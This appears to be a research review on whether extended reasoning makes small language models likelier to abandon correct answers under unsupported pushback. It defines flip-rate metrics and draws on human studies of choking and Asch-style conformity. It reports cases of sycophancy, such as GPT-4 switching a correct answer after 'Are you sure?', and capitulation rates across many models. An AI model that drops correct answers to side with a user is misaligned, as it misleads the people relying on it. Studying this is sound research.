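# Why added deliberation can degrade small models' robustness to social pressure

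## The question and how yielding is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can answer a question correctly and then drop the answer because a user objects. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reproduces an exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4. The user asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, and GPT-4 correctly named China. The user replied, without giving a reason, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 apologised and changed its answer to India, which it repeated when the user asked again.

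Pushback is an objection that brings no new evidence, from either a user or a peer such as another model. Capitulation is giving up a correct answer after pushback. It is a form of sycophancy, which means siding with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. Some small models capitulate more often when they reason first, even though working through the question again gives them a chance to confirm that they were right.

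### Reasoning and model size

Chain-of-thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer, either because a user asked for it or because the model was trained to. A thinking mode is a trained setting in which the model writes a separate block of reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before its reply. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Here it mostly means the length of the trace, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

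Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this question because thinking can be turned on or off in the same model. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the smaller Qwen3 models acquired both modes from the largest ones. When thinking is off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model goes straight to the answer.

Switching thinking mode off does not always stop the reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares six settings. In one, thinking mode is off but the prompt adds "Think step by step", so the model reasons in its ordinary reply instead. At the other extreme, the experimenter starts the reply with "The answer is" and the model can only complete it. "Without reasoning" can therefore mean different things in different experiments.

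In this report, a small model has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer. This cut-off is a convention, but it has some support. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trivia questions and then pushed back on their answers. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, right answers became wrong at 5.0 times the rate at which wrong answers became right. This ratio fell steadily with size, to 0.7 at 14 billion parameters. In Meta's Llama family, it fell from 3.6 at 1 billion to 1.0 at 8 billion. So these models became as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one at roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters.

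### The FlipFlop experiment

The "Are you sure?" test goes back to 2023. Its best-known early version is the FlipFlop experiment, which Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran on ten models in *Are You Sure?*. A simulated user gives the model a classification task, such as a multiple-choice science question, then challenges its answer, and the model replies again. If the second reply doesn't settle on an answer, the user asks for a final one. The experimenters then extract the first and last answers and compare them. A bare "Yes" to "Are you sure?" counts as keeping the first answer. The experimenters excluded model-task pairs with initial accuracy less than five points above guessing, because the model had little accuracy to lose.

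Over 67,640 conversations, the models on average changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. "Are you sure?" alone overturned 24.8% of correct answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" overturned 54.4%. Llama 2 7B gave up 65.5% of its correct answers and GPT-4 only 10.4%, but Claude 1.3, a leading commercial model of the period, gave up 59.9%. None of the ten models had a thinking mode, and the median reply to a challenge was 36 words long, so the results are a baseline for yielding without extended reasoning.

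### The flip rate and the effect of reasoning

The flip rate, *F*, is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pushback:

*F* = P(last answer wrong | first answer right)

For a model with *N* parameters, the effect of reasoning is the difference between two flip rates:

*D(N)* = *F* with reasoning − *F* without reasoning

The claim under test is that *D* is above zero for small models and falls as *N* grows. Either part could be true without the other. If *D* were positive and equal at every size, reasoning would weaken all models equally. If *D* fell with size but was negative throughout, reasoning would protect all models, but small ones less than large ones.

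A hypothetical example shows what *D* leaves out. A model answers 100 questions and then receives pushback on each answer. For now, the example excludes repaired errors.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 60 | 70 |
| Lost after pushback | 15 | 21 |
| Flip rate | 25% | 30% |
| Right after pushback | 45 | 49 |

*D* is +5 points, so reasoning has made the model less robust. It has also left the user with four more correct answers, and a paper could truthfully report either result.

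The two flip rates also cover different questions. Suppose the model with reasoning loses the same 15 of the original 60. Its other six losses then come from the ten questions it could solve only by reasoning. *D* is still +5, although reasoning has not weakened any answer the model could already give.

This is a realistic worry, because models hold some answers more firmly than others. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), an answer flips only when the push from a suggestion is at least as large as the first answer's lead over the suggested one. A lower flip rate may therefore reflect a larger initial lead rather than more resistance. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured firmness by asking most of their models each question 100 times before any pushback. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched to a newly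 suggested answer 7.0% of the time when its samples had all agreed, and 77.2% of the time when they had not.

One remedy is to compare only questions that the model gets right in both conditions. The choice of questions can change the size of an effect even when its direction stays the same. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) moved a formatting instruction from the objection to the question. Capitulation in Qwen2.5-3B rose by 14.3 points on the 42 questions it had answered correctly, but by 19.0 points on the 36 that a second model had also answered correctly.

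### Harmful and beneficial change

Pushback also leads models to repair wrong answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for the net effect. If *a* is the accuracy before pushback and *c* is the share of wrong answers that become right, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *aF*

and pushback raises accuracy only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *F*). In the invented example, suppose the model repairs 10% of its errors without reasoning and 40% with it. Final accuracy is then 49 and 61, a gap of twelve points instead of four, while *D* remains +5.

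Something similar happened in Lee's experiment with Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Thinking mode was off, but the model could reason in its ordinary reply. When Lee raised the limit on that reply from 96 to 1,024 tokens, the flip rate rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The correction rate rose much more, from 12.3% to 43.2%, and pushback went from lowering accuracy by 1.3 points to raising it by 5.7, an improvement that the flip rate alone would not have shown.

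The flip rate also gives a perfect score of zero to a model that never changes its answers, even wrong ones, and Laban and colleagues warned against training for that. Lee found a case of this in OLMo-2 7B, an open model. When it had to answer the challenge with no room to reason, it kept all its answers, right and wrong. When it could write full replies, it gave up 19.7% of the right answers and corrected 33.7% of the wrong ones.

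Researchers use different names for the two directions of change. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) calls them harmful and beneficial revision. The benchmark SycEval calls them "regressive" and "progressive" sycophancy and, as *FIGS* (2026) points out, adds both into one overall rate. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) shows how much such a total can hide. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about 65% of trials and Qwen2.5 7B in about 50%. But the two models abandoned a correct answer in nearly the same share of all trials, 23.4% for Llama and 22.9% for Qwen. Most of the gap came from answers that were wrong to begin with. Llama had fewer correct answers to lose, so its flip rate, the share of initially correct answers it abandoned, was still higher, at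 48.6% against 35.3%.

Changes in response to a valid correction also need a separate count. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) challenges correct answers with pushback that contains no information, and wrong answers with relevant evidence. The model should keep its answer in the first test and change it in the second. If a model corrects a wrong answer after a bare "Are you sure?", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have found its mistake or just guessed again. On a four-option question, a random switch away from a wrong answer gives the right one a third of the time.

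### Changes that happen without pushback

When a model answers the same questions twice, some answers change even without pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) account for this by rerunning each conversation with only the objection removed, then subtracting the changes in that control run from the changes under pushback. The correction can be large. On longer arithmetic problems, the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers with no objection. Smaller models also change answers when no one disagrees with them. Qu and colleagues showed four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters replies from six simulated peers who all said they were unsure, and the models still changed 25.3% of their answers. The figure was 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.3% for Mistral-7B.

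Reasoning has an effect of its own here. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), answers flip in both directions as the reasoning gets longer, with no user objecting. For the model s1-32B, flips from right to wrong overtook flips from wrong to right at about 5,000 tokens. An experiment on *D* therefore needs a control run with reasoning and another without. If *C* is the share of right answers lost in the control run, the corrected effect is

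(*F* − *C*, with reasoning) − (*F* − *C*, without reasoning)

In the invented example, suppose the model abandons 10% of its right answers with reasoning and 3% without when it is asked again with no objection. Subtracting these losses gives corrected flip rates of 20% with reasoning and 22% without, so *D* changes sign, from +5 to −2.

Several more mundane choices can move a flip rate by as much as the effects under study:

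- **Grading.** Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that searching a reply for the correct word understated capitulation by 18 to 24 points, because a model often mentions the right answer while retracting it.
- **Withdrawn answers.** In the same experiments Llama-3.2-1B dropped a correct answer without choosing another in 8.2% of cases, against 1.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These cases are capitulation, but a flip rate that counts only new wrong answers leaves them out.
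- **Sampling.** Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question. A model that capitulates in a fifth of its replies looks perfectly firm if the experimenter records only the most likely one.
- **Arithmetic.** In Aamir and Bin Adil's later work on eight models, running a model at lower numerical precision changed about one outcome label in ten. Some of those changes cancel in an average, but a *D* of two or three points from a single run deserves little trust.

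### Suggestions, objections and repeated challenges

Experimenters can also apply the pressure before the model has answered. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), the prompt contains a false addition statement and the user's agreement with it. Nearly all the models rejected such statements when the user expressed no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. This is sycophancy, but the model has no earlier answer to retract.

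The two designs also often differ in whether the user names an answer. A suggestion inside the question has to name one, but "Are you sure?" does not. To separate the effect of timing from that of naming an answer, Gupta and colleagues added a named answer to the later objection. On multiple-choice questions, the share of replies that matched the user's answer rose by 45.7 points in Qwen2.5-3B and by 48.9 points in Llama-3.1-8B. SycEval had reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer, but when both designs named an answer, that ordering reversed in three of five comparisons. A named answer may act as information as well as pressure, which is roughly social psychologists' distinction between informational and normative influence. Huang and Zhang found that the models most easily moved by a contrary opinion were not generally the ones most easily moved by a bare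 challenge, so a value of *D* measured under one kind of pressure may not apply to the other.

Most of these experiments challenge the model only once, but users may push back repeatedly. In the *SPINE* benchmark (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), collapse rates rose from 0–57% within five turns to 20–97% within 25, depending on the model and scenario. Longer conversations are also harder to score, because a model can give way and later recover. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, issued eight different challenges in random order. The most common pattern among models that gave way was to stay wrong for at least two rounds and then return to the correct answer. Scoring only the last reply would count those conversations as successes.

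## Experiments on people who perform worse under pressure

People sometimes do worse at a task because they attend to it more closely. Much of the evidence comes from research on choking under pressure, which Baumeister (1984) defined as a drop in performance when circumstances make doing well more important. A person chokes only if they perform below their usual level, so experiments also need to measure how they perform without pressure.

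*Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from American football. Between 2001 and 2019, professional kickers made 75% of regular-season field goal attempts from 40 to 55 yards. When less than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game, they made 66%.

Baumeister ran six experiments on coordination and skill. Three drew people's attention to how they were performing, and three applied pressure through implicit competition, a cash incentive or an audience. Performance fell in both sets. Baumeister concluded that pressure works by raising attention to the skill, although pressure and attention could also lower scores in different ways. People who were not normally self-conscious choked more. Not all later findings match this one. *Under pressure*, a review by Sosnowski and Brosnan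 (2023), cites a study in which self-conscious and anxious basketball players missed more free throws under pressure.

### Two accounts of choking

According to distraction theory, pressure makes people worry, and worry uses up working memory, the limited store in which a person holds and manipulates information during a task. A student who thinks about failing during a long calculation has less working memory left for the intermediate results. If so, pressure should hurt performance on tasks that need a lot of working memory but not on tasks that need little.

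According to explicit monitoring theory, people perform worse under pressure because they pay step-by-step attention to a skill that normally runs without it. Yu (2015) explains in *Choking under pressure* that beginners follow rules they can put into words and control each step through working memory. With practice, the skill becomes fast and automatic. Under pressure, people grow anxious to perform correctly and go back to controlling each step, which disrupts the automatic sequence. Pressure should therefore disrupt experts more than beginners, who are already attending to the steps.

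Few experiments measure that attention directly. *Choking Under Pressure* (DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues, 2011) describes one exception, Rob Gray's 2004 study of expert baseball players. The players batted in a simulator and, whenever a tone sounded, judged whether the bat was moving up or down. Under pressure they hit less well but judged the bat's direction more accurately. Distraction alone would not explain this, because a distracted batter should have become worse at both.

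Some researchers favour a third account, over-arousal, in which a large incentive excites people beyond the level at which they perform best. Yu describes a computer game in which players caught prey less often for a £5 reward than for 50p. Activity in the midbrain, a region involved in motivation, rose with their errors. Yu interprets the imaging evidence as supporting both over-arousal and distraction, but cautions that it partly relies on inferring a mental process from the active brain region. The three accounts are compatible, since one person could be worried, self-conscious and over-excited at once.

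### Golf putting

Explicit monitoring theory implies that a skill should hold up better under pressure if the learner never had explicit rules to return to. Masters (1992) tested this in *Knowledge, Knerves and Know-How*. One group of novices learned to putt from explicit instructions. Another learned without instructions while calling out random letters, which made it hard to work out rules. Both groups then putted for money in front of an evaluator. Those who had learned with explicit rules were more likely to fail.

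In *Limiting motor skill knowledge via incidental training protects against choking under pressure*, Lee and colleagues tested the same idea with sequences of movements. One group received cues that made them aware of the sequence, while the other learned it incidentally. Both then performed for cash, and incidental learning protected people from choking. This counts against over-arousal as the whole explanation because, as the Psychonomic Society's summary of the study points out, too much motivation should harm people whether or not they know how they perform the skill.

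Beilock and Carr (2001), in *On the Fragility of Skilled Performance*, trained people under the conditions that, according to each theory, make performance worse. According to Scientific American, 54 novices practised putting until they were highly skilled. One group practised normally. To get used to distraction, a second group listened for a target word in a recorded list while putting. To get used to attending to their own technique, a third group putted in front of a video camera, believing that experts would study the recording.

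All three groups then putted for a cash reward that depended on their performance. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reports that the first two groups became significantly less accurate than they had been just before, while the group that had trained in front of the camera became slightly more accurate. Practice with self-consciousness therefore gave protection that practice with distraction did not. However, the camera, unlike the word list, may also have accustomed that group to being judged, and so reduced their worry as well as their tendency to monitor themselves.

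Two other findings from putting are harder to explain by worry distracting people. Beilock and Carr tested people early and late in practice, and pressure improved their putting early on but harmed it once they were skilled. In an earlier study by Lewis and Linder (1997), skilled putters choked less if they counted backwards from 100 under pressure. If distraction were causing the choking, counting should have made it worse.

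An experiment by Beilock varied putting time instead of pressure. According to Scientific American, novices struggled when they tried to putt quickly, while experts putted worse when they took their time. This is one of the few results here in which extra time alone lowered performance. It fits the explicit monitoring theory, although the experiment did not record what the experts thought about during that time.

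### Arithmetic and working memory

Beilock and Carr also tested alphabet arithmetic, in which people add numbers to letters (C + 2 = E). Pressure harmed putting but not this task. Although this result seems to count against distraction theory, Beilock later argued that the theory had not been tested fairly. Choking research had relied on movement skills, and a well-practised movement needs too little working memory for worry to interfere with it. A fair test required a mentally demanding task that practice had not made automatic.

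Beilock chose modular arithmetic. In a typical problem, the solver judges whether 42 ≡ 18 (mod 4) is true by subtracting 18 from 42 and dividing the result by 4. There is no remainder, so the answer is "true". Single-digit problems are easy, but subtracting two-digit numbers can require borrowing, and the solver has to keep the intermediate steps in mind.

Beilock's dissertation reports four experiments, and Beilock, Kulp, Holt and Carr published this line of work in 2004. Pressure lowered accuracy only on the hardest problems, and only before people had practised them. In the fourth experiment, people saw some problems once, some twice and some 50 times before a high-pressure test. Pressure still lowered accuracy on hard problems they had seen only once or twice, but not on those they had seen 50 times. They had seen the repeated problems often enough to remember the answers and no longer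 needed to calculate. Familiarity with the method doesn't explain the difference, because by then everyone had practised it plenty.

This result supports distraction theory and limits what explicit monitoring can explain. Recalling a familiar answer is fast and takes little attention, like a practised putt, yet pressure did not disrupt it. So evidence that attention spoils a golf swing does not show that it spoils recall, which, unlike a swing, may have no steps that a person can inspect and interfere with. DeCaro, Rotar and colleagues (2010) describe the same pattern across several studies: pressure harms multi-step problems but spares single-step problems and hard ones whose answers people have memorised.

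Beilock and Carr (2005), in *When High-Powered People Fail*, found that pressure harmed only people with high working-memory capacity, and only on the most demanding problems. If worry uses up working memory, one might instead expect people with little of it to be most at risk. Sosnowski and Brosnan report a similar result for Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the image that completes a visual pattern. Pressure lowered scores only on the items that needed the most working memory, and people with high capacity lost more accuracy.

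The likely reason is a difference in strategy. People with more working memory can use demanding methods that normally give them an advantage, but pressure takes away the capacity those methods need. People with less may already rely on shortcuts, so pressure has less to disrupt. Beilock and DeCaro (2007) found that people with high capacity switched under pressure to the simpler strategies that others used, which helped them on problems where a simple strategy worked best. Working memory capacity is therefore a poor predictor of how well someone withstands pressure, which complicates any comparison between the people in these experiments and small language models.

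Time limits should be considered separately from social pressure. The review *Stress, Time Pressure, Strategy Selection and Math Anxiety in Mathematics* covers 19 studies of arithmetic, eight that applied social pressure and eleven that limited time. A time limit can make a slow, accurate method unusable, so a lower score may reflect a sensible change of method rather than choking.

### Matching the pressure to the task

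By the early 2000s, putting seemed to support one theory and arithmetic the other, but the two tasks differ in many ways, including whether they involve movement. *Choking and Excelling Under Pressure* (Markman, Maddox and Worthy, 2006) therefore compared two nearly identical tasks in which people learned to sort images into two categories. The rule-based task had a simple rule that people could put into words, and they found it by testing one idea after another, which takes working memory. The information-integration task combined several features in a way that is hard to put into words, and people learn such categories better by picking up the overall pattern than by looking for a rule.

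The participants could earn money for themselves and a partner by reaching a performance target. This pressure made learning worse on the rule-based task and better on the information-integration task. Distraction theory predicts both results, because a person too distracted to test rules will benefit if testing rules was the wrong approach. Explicit monitoring theory wrongly predicts that pressure would harm learning on the information-integration task.

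DeCaro and colleagues suspected the type of pressure was the reason. They distinguished outcome pressure, where money draws attention to the result, from monitoring pressure, where an observer draws attention to the performance itself. People sorted images into categories, and the images varied in background colour, symbol shape, symbol colour and number of symbols. In the rule-based task, a category might contain every image with a red symbol. In the information-integration task, three features each counted as +1 or −1, and an image belonged to category A if the sum was above zero. People practised until they got eight in a row right.

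The first experiment put no pressure on its 103 students. After a baseline round, some students watched for the letter S between images, which distracted them. The others thought about how they would sort each image and rated their confidence before answering, which made them monitor their own decisions. The second experiment, with 130 students, replaced these tasks with pressure. One group worked to earn $10 each for themselves and a partner, another worked in front of a camera and an experimenter, and a control group had no added pressure.

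The table gives the change in the logarithm of the number of attempts people needed, relative to each person's baseline. Positive numbers mean slower learning, and bold marks statistically significant changes.

| Condition | Rule-based task | Information-integration task |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for a letter | **+0.17** | +0.06 |
| Rating confidence | −0.03 | **+0.17** |
| No added pressure | +0.04 | +0.03 |
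| Outcome pressure | **+0.16** | −0.11 |
| Monitoring pressure | +0.03 | **+0.19** |

Outcome pressure had much the same effect as a distracting task, and monitoring pressure had much the same effect as confidence ratings. People felt about equally pressured in both conditions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the pressure at 4.95 under outcome pressure and 5.15 under monitoring pressure, compared with 4.29 in the control group. The difference in results is therefore unlikely to come from one group feeling more pressure.

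DeCaro and colleagues also modelled how people sorted the images. On the information-integration task, those who rated their confidence relied more on simple rules, such as putting every green symbol in category A. Such a rule sorts three-quarters of the images correctly, so it seems to work, but it keeps people from learning the full pattern. Confidence ratings and monitoring pressure each reduced use of the best strategy by 11 percentage points. The harm thus came from people replacing good judgements they could not explain with a worse, explicit rule.

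A third experiment combined each harmful pressure with each of the two extra tasks. On camera, people learned the information-integration categories more slowly if they also rated their confidence (+0.24), but not if they watched for a letter (−0.01). Under outcome pressure, rule-based learning was slower with the letter task (+0.22), and the change with confidence ratings was smaller and not significant (+0.10). Only 37 students took part, and none worked under pressure without an extra task. The claim that the right extra task cancels the harm therefore depends partly on a comparison with the previous experiment.

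The fourth experiment tested a movement skill. Students pressed keys as a square moved around a screen, unaware that its positions often followed a repeating sequence of twelve. After training, they responded about 10% faster to the sequence than to random positions. This advantage stayed at 10% under outcome pressure but fell to 5% under monitoring pressure. The evidence for this drop is weaker than the evidence from the sorting tasks, because the overall difference between the three groups was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06).

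These experiments are good evidence that the effect of attention depends on the task. The evidence for dividing pressure into two types is weaker. Beilock describes the pressure in the 2001 putting study as a cash reward. Under that division, a cash reward should not harm a practised movement, yet putting got worse. DeCaro and colleagues, however, classify that study as combining both types of pressure. In one of Baumeister's experiments, a cash incentive also lowered performance on a skill.

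### Later tests of the two accounts

Pennanen and Oksama (2026) review several direct comparisons of outcome and monitoring pressure in *Pressure in the spotlight*. In one, people returned table-tennis serves while deciding which shot to play. Outcome pressure made only their decisions worse, and monitoring pressure made only their shots worse, as DeCaro and colleagues would predict. Other results do not fit that prediction. In one study, an observer's presence harmed performance on a test of attention, especially among people with high working-memory capacity. In another, outcome pressure alone harmed simple movements.

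Pennanen and Oksama's own experiment also went against the prediction. Thirty students watched four moving pointers and clicked to reset each one as it reached its target. Because the task required people to keep dividing their attention, the researchers had predicted that outcome pressure would lower scores and that monitoring pressure would not. Scores averaged 126.1 without pressure, 128.4 under outcome pressure and 123.5 under monitoring pressure, and the differences were not significant. Eye tracking also showed no significant change in how people divided their attention.

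The pressure may have been too weak. The students' pupils widened, a sign of stress, but the students did not report significantly more anxiety or effort, and some doubted the instructions. Pennanen and Oksama then looked only at the 15 students whose pupils had widened most. In this group the average score fell from 135.8 without pressure to 108.8 under monitoring pressure, but the change under outcome pressure was not significant. Pennanen and Oksama suggest that self-consciousness disrupted precise mouse movements.

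That explanation was proposed after the results were known. The overall averages imply that the other 15 students improved by about 22 points under monitoring pressure, from roughly 116 to 138. Being watched may have helped one half and harmed the other, but dividing a small group in two can also produce opposite differences by chance, so the experiment adds little support to either theory.

Professional darts provides far more data. Ötting, Deutscher and colleagues (2020), in *Performance under pressure in skill tasks*, analysed 32,274 turns by 122 players in which the player had a chance to finish a leg (one game within a match). They measured pressure by how likely the opponent was to finish on the next turn and adjusted for the difficulty of the player's own finish. Explicit monitoring theory would predict choking here, since a professional's throw is about as practised as a movement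 can be. They found no effect of pressure on average. The uncertainty in their estimate leaves room for a loss of only about two percentage points between the lowest and highest pressure.

The result is less informative about the most tense moments. Only 559 turns came from legs that would decide the match, and the estimate for those turns is about eight times less precise, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. Ötting and colleagues also point out that the sample is selective, because people who choke may never become professionals. Their study is evidence that experts do not inevitably choke, but it does not measure how many promising players dropped out because they did.

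Smoulder and colleagues found much larger effects in three rhesus monkeys. The monkeys had to reach for a target quickly and accurately, and a signal indicated the size of the reward. They did better as the reward rose from small to large, but their success rates fell by 25.2%, 9.6% and 17.2% for a rare "jackpot" worth ten times the medium reward. In further tests with one monkey, neither a rare reward of ordinary size nor a frequent jackpot caused a significant drop.

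The monkeys failed on jackpot trials partly because they were too careful. Their first movement covered less of the distance, they spent longer closing in on the target, and they more often stopped short or ran out of time. Smoulder and colleagues see this as closest to explicit monitoring. If they are right, the effect does not require verbal rules or worries. But slowing down for accuracy is also a reasonable response to a valuable target, and it became a mistake only because the task had a time limit. The monkeys also made more false starts on jackpot trials, which looks more like over-arousal. The pressure came from a reward, so this is another case of outcome pressure harming a movement skill.

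Pressure does not always harm performance. In capuchin monkeys, *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task* found effects ranging from a 5% drop in performance to a 10% gain. *The Impact of Social Pressure and Monetary Incentive on Cognitive Control* reports that social pressure improved people's performance on a test of attention, apparently because they prepared for each trial instead of reacting to it. Research on musicians' focus of attention is also inconsistent. In *Focus of attention in musical learning and music performance*, Hohagen and Immerz (2024) reviewed 15 studies with 401 participants and found that no focus was consistently better than the others.

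There is fairly strong evidence that worry disrupts demanding calculation, and that paying attention to practised movements and judgements can disrupt some of them. It is much harder to predict whether a particular kind of pressure will have either effect. Sosnowski and Brosnan add that nearly all the human studies used people from Western, industrialised countries, so the size of these effects elsewhere is largely unknown.

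### Pressure without a wrong answer to adopt

In these experiments the pressure comes from money, competition or observers, and nobody argues for a wrong answer. In DeCaro and colleagues' sorting tasks, the computer also accurately told people whether each choice was right, whereas a user who objects to a model's correct answer gives it misleading feedback.

The experiments also measure performance by counting missed putts, wrong sums and the attempts needed to learn a category. They do not challenge a correct first answer and ask again, so they have no equivalent of the flip rate. Someone could make mistakes in a calculation under pressure and still defend a correct answer when questioned, or calculate perfectly and then give in to be polite.

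Most of the studies also change the pressure and infer its effect on people's thinking. The studies with confidence ratings and slow putts come closer to changing deliberation directly, and in both, performance fell on tasks that people do best without analysis. Neither involved another person's opinion, which is central to experiments on conformity and persuasion.

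## Experiments on how thinking affects people's resistance to influence

### Asch's line judgements

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments put people in much the same position as a model facing pushback. They could see the right answer, but other people contradicted it without giving a reason. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) tested 123 male college students, who each usually joined seven to nine others for what seemed to be a vision test. On each of 18 trials, everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were all working for Asch, and on 12 of these trials they gave the same wrong answer before the student spoke. Their line was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short.

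The students answered wrongly on 36.8% of the critical trials. The error rate was 0.7% among 37 people who judged the lines without hearing anyone else's answers, so the majority caused nearly all the students' errors. The 36.8% is therefore close to a flip rate, except that the students heard the others before answering. In that respect, the design is more like including a suggestion in a question than objecting after an answer.

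Students differed widely in how often they yielded. While 24% never yielded, the other 76% yielded at least once, including 27% who yielded on at least eight of the 12 trials. Six students yielded every time, so 95% resisted at least once. According to the British Psychological Society, Griggs reviewed 20 textbooks and found that 16 mentioned the 76% figure and none mentioned the 95% figure.

Yielding also grew little over the session. Asch showed the series of lines twice without a break, and errors on critical trials rose only from 35% in the first half to 38% in the second. Language models in the *SPINE* benchmark collapsed much more often as conversations went on, but the user kept pressing them on a single scenario, whereas Asch's students moved on to a new pair of cards each time.

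How often people yield to a wrong majority depends a good deal on who takes part. Some later versions of Asch's experiment found error rates similar to his, and others found much lower ones. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the procedure with five confederates, people who pose as participants, and found errors on 33% of trials. In a 1980 British replication described in Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, Perrin and Spencer saw a student join the wrong majority in only one of 396 trials. Their students were studying engineering, mathematics or chemistry, and may have trusted their own measurements more than most people would. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries and found that conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s and tended to be higher in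 collectivist countries.

### Informational and normative influence

Asch interviewed the students afterwards. According to Simply Psychology, a few had come to see the majority's line as the right match. Some had decided that their own eyes must be at fault, while others had seen the lines correctly but gone along to avoid standing out.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of influence that could produce these reactions. Informational influence leads a person to accept what someone else says as evidence about reality, while normative influence leads them to do what others expect, for instance to avoid ridicule. Thinking should affect the two differently. Someone who treats the group's answer as evidence can weigh it against what they see, and may end up with a better or a worse answer,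 but someone who already knows the answer and only wants to fit in gains nothing by examining the lines again.

Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students on a version of Asch's task with three confederates and 24 critical trials. Some students sat with the confederates and answered aloud, while others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons as lights seemed to show what the other participants had chosen. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction when face to face and 5.92 behind the partitions. Because people judging alone make almost no errors, Deutsch and Gerard took the errors behind the partitions as a sign that people also use others' answers as evidence. Some of those errors may still have been normative (made to fit in with the group), since many students had not realised that their answers were anonymous.

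Normative influence could also be much stronger. Deutsch and Gerard told another set of students, also behind partitions, that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students made more errors, an average of 12.47, which was more than half of the critical trials, even though every error counted against the group. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obligated to the others, but nobody did in the condition without a group reward.

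### Committing to an answer first

In some conditions, the students wrote down their own answer before learning anyone else's. The table shows the average number of errors in the majority's direction, out of 24.

| What the student wrote first | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| An answer on a pad, erased after each trial | not tested | 3.90 |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
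| An answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Students who wrote their first judgement on a sheet that nobody would collect made about three-quarters fewer errors, and signing the sheet did not reduce errors further. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with the unsigned sheet still felt that others could see what they had written. An erasable pad removed that possibility and cut errors by only a third. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad worked by stopping students from misremembering their first judgement after seeing the others' answers. The larger effect of the sheets would then come partly from students not wanting to look inconsistent.

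A model that receives pushback has made a similar commitment, because its first answer is already in the conversation. If models behaved like these students, they would rarely give in. But they might hold to a wrong answer just as firmly. Deutsch and Gerard could not test this, because the confederates were wrong on every trial where they contradicted what the students saw.

On half the trials, the experimenters removed the lines before anyone answered, so the students had to rely on memory. The students made somewhat more errors on these trials (2.60 per series) than on trials with the lines in view (2.20). Those who started with the memory trials also made more errors in total than those who started with the lines in view (5.71 against 4.12). Giving in when they were unsure seems to have made it easier for them to give in again when they could see the lines.

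### Trying harder to be right

If people yield in Asch's line-judging task because they don't much care about the length of a line, they should yield less when accuracy matters to them. Franzen and Mader found that errors in this task fell from 33% to 25% when participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that the effect of incentives on conformity depends on how hard the task is. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the procedure. Participants saw a photo of one person, then picked that person out of a line-up of four. Before they answered, two confederates gave the same wrong answer. The photo stayed up for five seconds and the line-up for ten in the easy version, compared with half a second and one second in the hard version. The experimenters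 told some participants that the test measured eyewitness ability and that the most accurate would receive $20, and told the others that it was only a pilot study.

People with a reason to be accurate went along with the confederates less often than the others did on the easy version of the task, but more often on the hard version. A second study also found more conformity on a hard task when the incentive was high. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains the reversal by distinguishing normative from informational influence. When the task was easy, people who cared about accuracy relied on what they had seen, while people who cared less tended to go along for normative reasons. When it was hard, people who wanted to be right treated the confederates' answers as information.

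Following the confederates on the hard version was fairly sensible, because after a half-second glimpse of a face, two witnesses who agree are often better evidence than one's own impression. They were wrong here only because the experimenters had told them to be. Money also adds pressure, which distraction theory would predict leads to more mistakes on a demanding task. But worry alone would spread the extra mistakes over all three wrong faces, and Baron and colleagues counted only the mistakes that matched the confederates' choice.

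These incentives did not control how much people thought. Participants who could earn money may have looked more carefully, deliberated for longer or cared less about seeming awkward. Extra effort could also help less on the hard version, because participants saw a face for only half a second and could not recall details they had never taken in. Those who studied it for five seconds remembered it clearly.

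### Distraction and counterarguments

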